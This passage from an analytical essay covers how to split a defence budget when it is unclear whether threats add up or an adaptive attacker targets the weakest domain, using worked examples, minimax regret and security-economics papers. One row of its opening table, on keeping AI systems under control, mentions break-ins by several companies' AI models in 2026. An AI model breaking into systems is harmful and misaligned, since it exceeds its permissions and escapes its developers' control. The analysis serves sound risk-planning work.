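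| Installing fixes | Computers | Weakest-link within a network, summation across separate users | Median of 43 days for critical flaws (Axios) | Automatic updates, and minimum standards for critical networks |
| Screening DNA orders | Suppliers | Weakest-link if customers can identify the gaps, summation if they can't | US rules bind only federally funded buyers (NTI) | Coverage of every supplier, with remaining gaps kept hard to identify |
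| Developing vaccines and drugs | Research projects | Better-shot | Past vaccine research, with little evidence specific to AI | Several promising projects with different weaknesses |
| Air filtration and masks | Buildings and people | Summation with a threshold, weakest-link across essential services | How infections spread, with little recent evidence | Essential workers first, then the most infections prevented per dollar |
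| Preventing misuse of AI models | Models capable of helping | Weakest-link | Open-weight models six to seven months behind in cyber (Epoch AI) | Similar safeguards on the most capable closed models, and faster repairs during the delay |
| Resisting mass persuasion | People in the audience | Summation, sometimes with a threshold | Experiments, with little evidence from real campaigns (Bengio and colleagues) | The most people protected per dollar, with extra for close votes |
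| Keeping AI systems under control | Developers | Summation for accidents, weakest-link for theft | Break-ins by several companies' models in 2026 | The most risk removed per dollar, and a minimum level of security against theft |

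## Choosing an allocation when the aggregation rule is uncertain

A planner is rarely certain whether several threats are independent or come from an attacker who picks the least protected domain. Some observations can narrow this down, and if the planner is still unsure, they can choose a budget that does reasonably well either way.

### Questions that reveal the rule

More protection in the strongest domain lowers the total risk under summation, but not under the weakest-link rule. Inside a single system, a planner can test which rule fits by strengthening the best-defended part and repeating the same mock attack. If the testers succeed as often as before because they never needed to go through that part, the weakest-link rule fits. Across domains, the planner can look at what the strongest defence has stopped. If it often catches accidents, or attackers who had no other plan, improving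 it still lowers the total risk.

The planner can test whether a second defence would make up for a failure in the first by running exercises that begin with the first already beaten. An exercise might start after a supplier has filled a dangerous DNA order, and measure how often public health agencies still contain the resulting outbreak. If they sometimes do, the two defences are layers.

To judge whether a blocked attacker would move elsewhere, and how fast, the planner needs to compare attacks in other places before and after a new defence appears. Airport metal detectors are still the best-studied case. According to the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders found that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one, so the total number of incidents didn't change. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises a meta-analysis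 that also found a significant rise in other kinds of terrorism after airports tightened security. But four of the five studies in the meta-analysis used data from 1968 to 1988, and a review from Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counterterrorism measure. The evidence that some attackers switch is therefore much better than any estimate of how many do. Protection can also reduce crime at places it doesn't cover, which criminologists call a diffusion of benefits.

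How quickly attackers can switch to another threat matters because the planner can also adjust. If blocked hackers would need three years to learn virology and a new biological defence takes one year to build, the planner can watch for signs of switching and then build it. The defence has to be in place beforehand if it takes years to build and attackers can switch in a week.

### When two rules remain possible

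Suppose the planner is still unsure after these questions whether the threats in the earlier two-threat example arise by chance or come from an adaptive attacker. The planner has four units to spend, and money is four times as effective in the first domain as in the second. Let q be the probability that the threats come from an adaptive attacker. The chance of catastrophe is roughly the larger of the two risks in that case, and roughly their sum if the threats arise by chance, which has probability 1 − q.

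| Split | Spending on first / second domain | Sum of risks (chance threats) | Largest risk (adaptive attacker) | Average at q = 25% | Average at q = 50% | Average at q = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-minimising | 1.9 / 2.1 | 7.4% | 5.9% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 6.3% |
| Levelled | 0.8 / 3.2 | 9.0% | 4.5% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.6% |

Levelling adds 1.58 percentage points of risk if the threats arise by chance and removes 1.44 points if the attacker adapts. If q is the probability that the attacker adapts, the two splits have equal expected risk when 1.58(1 − q) = 1.44q, which gives a q of about 52%.

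The planner doesn't have to choose either of them. Let p₁ and p₂ be the residual risks. As long as the second is at least as large as the first, the average chance of catastrophe is

(1 − q)(p₁ + p₂) + qp₂ = (1 − q)p₁ + p₂

The second risk counts in full whoever or whatever is behind the threats, while the first counts only if they arise by chance. A little extra money lowers the first risk at a rate of p₁ and the second at a rate of p₂/4. At the best split, the planner gains equally from either, so (1 − q)p₁ = p₂/4, or

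p₂/p₁ = 4(1 − q)

When q is zero, the ratio is 4, which is the risk-minimising split. It falls to 1 when q reaches 75%, and from there on the planner should equalise the risks. At a q of 50% the ratio is 2, so the planner spends about 1.35 on the first domain and 2.65 on the second, leaving risks of 2.6% and 5.2%. The average chance of catastrophe is then 6.5%, compared with 6.7% for either split in the table. This gain is small, about the same as from a 4% larger budget. The compromise is more valuable as insurance, because it leaves a total risk of 7.7% against chance threats and 5.2% against an adaptive attacker, both fairly close to the best possible.

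If risk falls exponentially with spending in both domains, and money is k times as effective in one as in the other, full levelling is best when q, the probability that the attacker is adaptive, is at least 1 − 1/k. For Cromwell and Drozd's chemical plant and bridge, k was 1.5, so the threshold is one third. The threshold rises with k, so the planner must be more confident that the attacker is adaptive before levelling fully when the effectiveness of money differs more between the domains.

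### How many attempts each threat gets

These thresholds assume that an adaptive attacker makes a single attempt, while each chance threat makes its own. *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers* (Shan and Zhuang, 2013) uses almost the same formula but gives both kinds of attacker the same number of attacks. If chance produced only one attack in the two-threat example, equally likely in either domain, the original two splits would tie at a q of 35%, and full levelling would be best once q reached 60%.

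Shan and Zhuang test their model on a budget of $675 million for 47 American urban areas. In one case, a non-strategic attacker strikes only New York or Chicago, with equal probability. A government that plans for this attacker spends everything on those two cities and expects to lose $7.5 million in an attack. This leaves San Francisco unprotected, and a strategic attacker would do $57 million of damage there. If the government instead equalizes expected losses across the six most valuable areas, it expects to lose $20.9 million in an attack on any of them. Wrongly assuming a non-strategic attacker adds about $36 million to the expected loss, while wrongly assuming a strategic one adds about $13 million. Equalizing is the better plan whenever the chance of a strategic attacker is above 27%.

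They conclude that assuming a strategic attacker is usually safer, though they admit that this can be wrong in extreme cases. The two-threat example gives this advice less support, because its risk-minimising split protects both domains and so leaves an adaptive attacker no undefended target like San Francisco.

Using a single q also means assuming that an attacker either finds the weakest domain every time or doesn't look for it. *Allocating Limited Resources to Protect a Massive Number of Targets* (2019) replaces this assumption with a parameter, λ, for how well the attacker chooses. When λ is zero, the attacker picks targets at random, and as λ grows, the attacker comes closer to always picking the best one. This is more realistic for attackers with incomplete information, but the planner has to estimate another number.

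### Attackers and chance together

Chance threats and adaptive attackers can also exist together. If the planner in the two-threat example faced the two chance threats plus one attempt by an adaptive attacker, the total risk would be roughly p₁ + 2p₂. The best ratio of risks is again 2, so the planner should choose the same 1.35/2.65 split as when q is 50%. Full levelling would be best only if the attacker could make at least three attempts.

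Zhuang and Bier develop a full model of such a mixture, in which each target may suffer a terrorist attack or a natural disaster. The defender buys separate protection against each, and the attacker decides how much effort to put into each target. If the defender buys both kinds of protection, the last dollar spent on each must bring the same benefit. If the attacker can see the defences first, the defender must include the attacker's reaction when calculating that benefit.

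The reaction can be large. In one of their examples, the chance that an attack does damage is

a/(10(a + d + c))

where a is the attacker's effort, d is the defender's spending and c is the security that the target already has. Suppose c is 1 and the attacker values success as much as 100 units of effort. With no spending on defence, the attacker puts in 2.16 units and has a 6.8% chance of success. If the defender spends 1.5 units and the attacker's effort stays the same, the chance falls to 4.6%. In fact the attacker raises the effort to 2.5 units, and the chance falls only to 5.0%. The attacker gives up altogether once the defender spends 9 units.

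Adding targets can also change which threats the defender should protect against. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with one target protects it only against terrorism. When the defender also has a second target, which the attacker values 30 times as much, the defender protects the first only against natural disasters and the second only against terrorism. Zhuang and Bier conclude that hardening many separate targets against terrorism tends to become less cost-effective as their number grows, which favours protection against natural disasters and measures that work against every hazard. *Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) adds such all-hazards protection to the model as a third option.

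However, attackers in the model don't always switch targets. If each extra unit of effort uses the same resources as the last and total effort is unlimited, the attacker decides about each target separately, so strengthening one doesn't divert attacks to another. Attackers switch only when they are short of something, such as money, skilled people or time. If AI eased these shortages enough, an attacker might strike in several domains at once, and the risks would again add up.

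Zhuang and Bier offer their results as qualitative insights because the model's inputs are hard to estimate. The two-threat example is meant as a qualitative insight for the same reason.

### Planning with invented probabilities

A critic could fairly object that nobody knows q, and that a formula makes a guess look like knowledge. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls this false precision "incredible certitude". One form is "dueling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions. For example, one adviser might assume that threats are independent and another that the attacker adapts, and each might recommend an exact budget to the planner.

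In the two-threat example, a rough guess at q is good enough. A planner who assumes q is 50% when it is actually 25% or 75% ends up with at most 0.2 percentage points more risk than necessary. The best budget depends more on the relative effectiveness of money, which is also an invented number.

The planner can also ignore q and minimise the largest possible regret. Regret is the risk a split leaves minus the lowest risk achievable if the planner had known which kind of threat to expect. The risk-minimising split has a regret of 1.44 points against an adaptive attacker, and the levelled split has 1.58 points against chance threats; each has none against the other kind of threat. The split with the smallest maximum regret spends 1.23 on the first domain and 2.77 on the second. It leaves risks of 2.9% and 5.0% in those domains, and its regret is 0.51 points against either kind of threat.

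Manski (2025) explains in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* why this criterion favours mixtures. When nobody knows which of two medical treatments is better, giving everyone in a large population the same one risks a gross error. Giving each treatment to part of the population guarantees some regret but limits the worst case.

Minimax regret and minimising the worst outcome can lead to different allocations. In the two-threat example, every split that leaves some risk in both domains does worse against chance threats, where both risks count, than against an attacker with one attempt. A planner who looked only at the worst outcome would therefore prepare for chance and ignore the attacker. *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2014) gives a case with three targets and an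 attacker whose aims are unclear. If the first target is attacked, the defender loses 7 when it is unprotected and 6 when it is protected, so protection there hardly helps. The worst-case rule still puts all the protection on that target, with a maximum regret of 11. Minimax regret divides protection 34/44/22 across the three targets and cuts the maximum regret to 6.2.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, object that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely on an arbitrary choice of scenarios instead. When a budget is divided between two domains, at most two scenarios determine the allocation, however many the planner lists, so whoever writes the most extreme scenarios may decide it.

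They also point out that adding an option can change the decision even if the planner rejects it. Suppose a contractor offers the planner in the two-threat example a package that would leave risks of 0.1% and 6.5%. Its total of 6.6% is lower than any other option's against chance threats, but it does badly against an adaptive attacker, so minimax regret rejects it. The offer still raises the regret of every other split against chance threats, which moves the planner's choice from 1.23/2.77 to 1.56/2.44. A contractor who sells defences for the first domain could therefore gain by making an offer that was sure to be rejected. A planner who used a q of 50% would also reject the package, but would keep the original split.

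The statistician Herman Chernoff made the underlying criticism in 1954. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) argues that it isn't a sound reason to dismiss minimax regret, because when the criterion picks out a single option, no other option is at least as good in every case and better in some. That is a fair defence of the choice, but bidders can still manipulate the list of options.

Anderson and Zachary describe a middle way, in which the planner gives a range of probabilities and guards against the worst of them. If the planner is sure only that q is between 20% and 50%, minimising the largest average regret over that range gives the 1.35/2.65 split again. This approach uses the available evidence about attackers without requiring an exact figure, and seems the best choice when evidence about switching is as thin as it is now. The choice of criterion can matter little, since at a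 q of 50% the minimax-regret split and the compromise leave almost the same average risk.

### Misjudging the weakest domain

The planner may also be wrong about which domain is weakest. Suppose the attacker in the two-threat example is certain to be adaptive, but one of the domains starts at a 20% risk instead of 10%. The planner thinks each domain is equally likely to be the riskier one, but the attacker will find out which it is. Equalising the planner's best estimates of risk in the two domains still means spending 0.8 and 3.2. The attacker then has a 9.0% chance of success, whichever domain is weaker.

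Spending 1.35 and 2.65 does better on average. The attacker's chance of success is 5.2% if the first domain is the weaker one and 10.3% if the second is, which averages 7.7%. Because the attacker might pick either domain, the planner again gains by favouring the one where money is more effective. Uncertainty about which domain is weaker therefore moves the best budget split back towards the summation answer, even when the attacker is sure to look for the weaker one.

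### Defences that cannot be moved

A planner who expects to learn more may want to hold some money back, especially if defences are permanent once built. Every split between the risk-minimising one and the levelled one allocates at least 0.8 units to the first domain and 2.1 to the second. The planner can therefore commit those 2.9 units now and decide later how to divide the other 1.1.

Until the planner spends the 1.1 units held in reserve, the total risk from chance threats is 10.4%, compared with 7.7% under the compromise. A reserve makes sense only if useful evidence is likely to arrive early in the period the budget has to cover. Manski suggests revising a mixed policy as results come in, but that works better when each period brings a new group of patients than when the first bad result could be the catastrophe.

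Nguyen and colleagues warn that reducing uncertainty for its own sake often fails to improve a decision, and recommend asking experts about whatever could change the plan. If q is 50%, learning for certain whether the attacker adapts would lower the average risk from 6.5% to 6.0%. That information would be worth up to 0.4 units, a tenth of the budget, provided the planner received it before committing the money.

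Flexible defences also make it easier to change the allocation later. Trained staff, for example, can often move to a new problem faster than a planner can replace specialised equipment.
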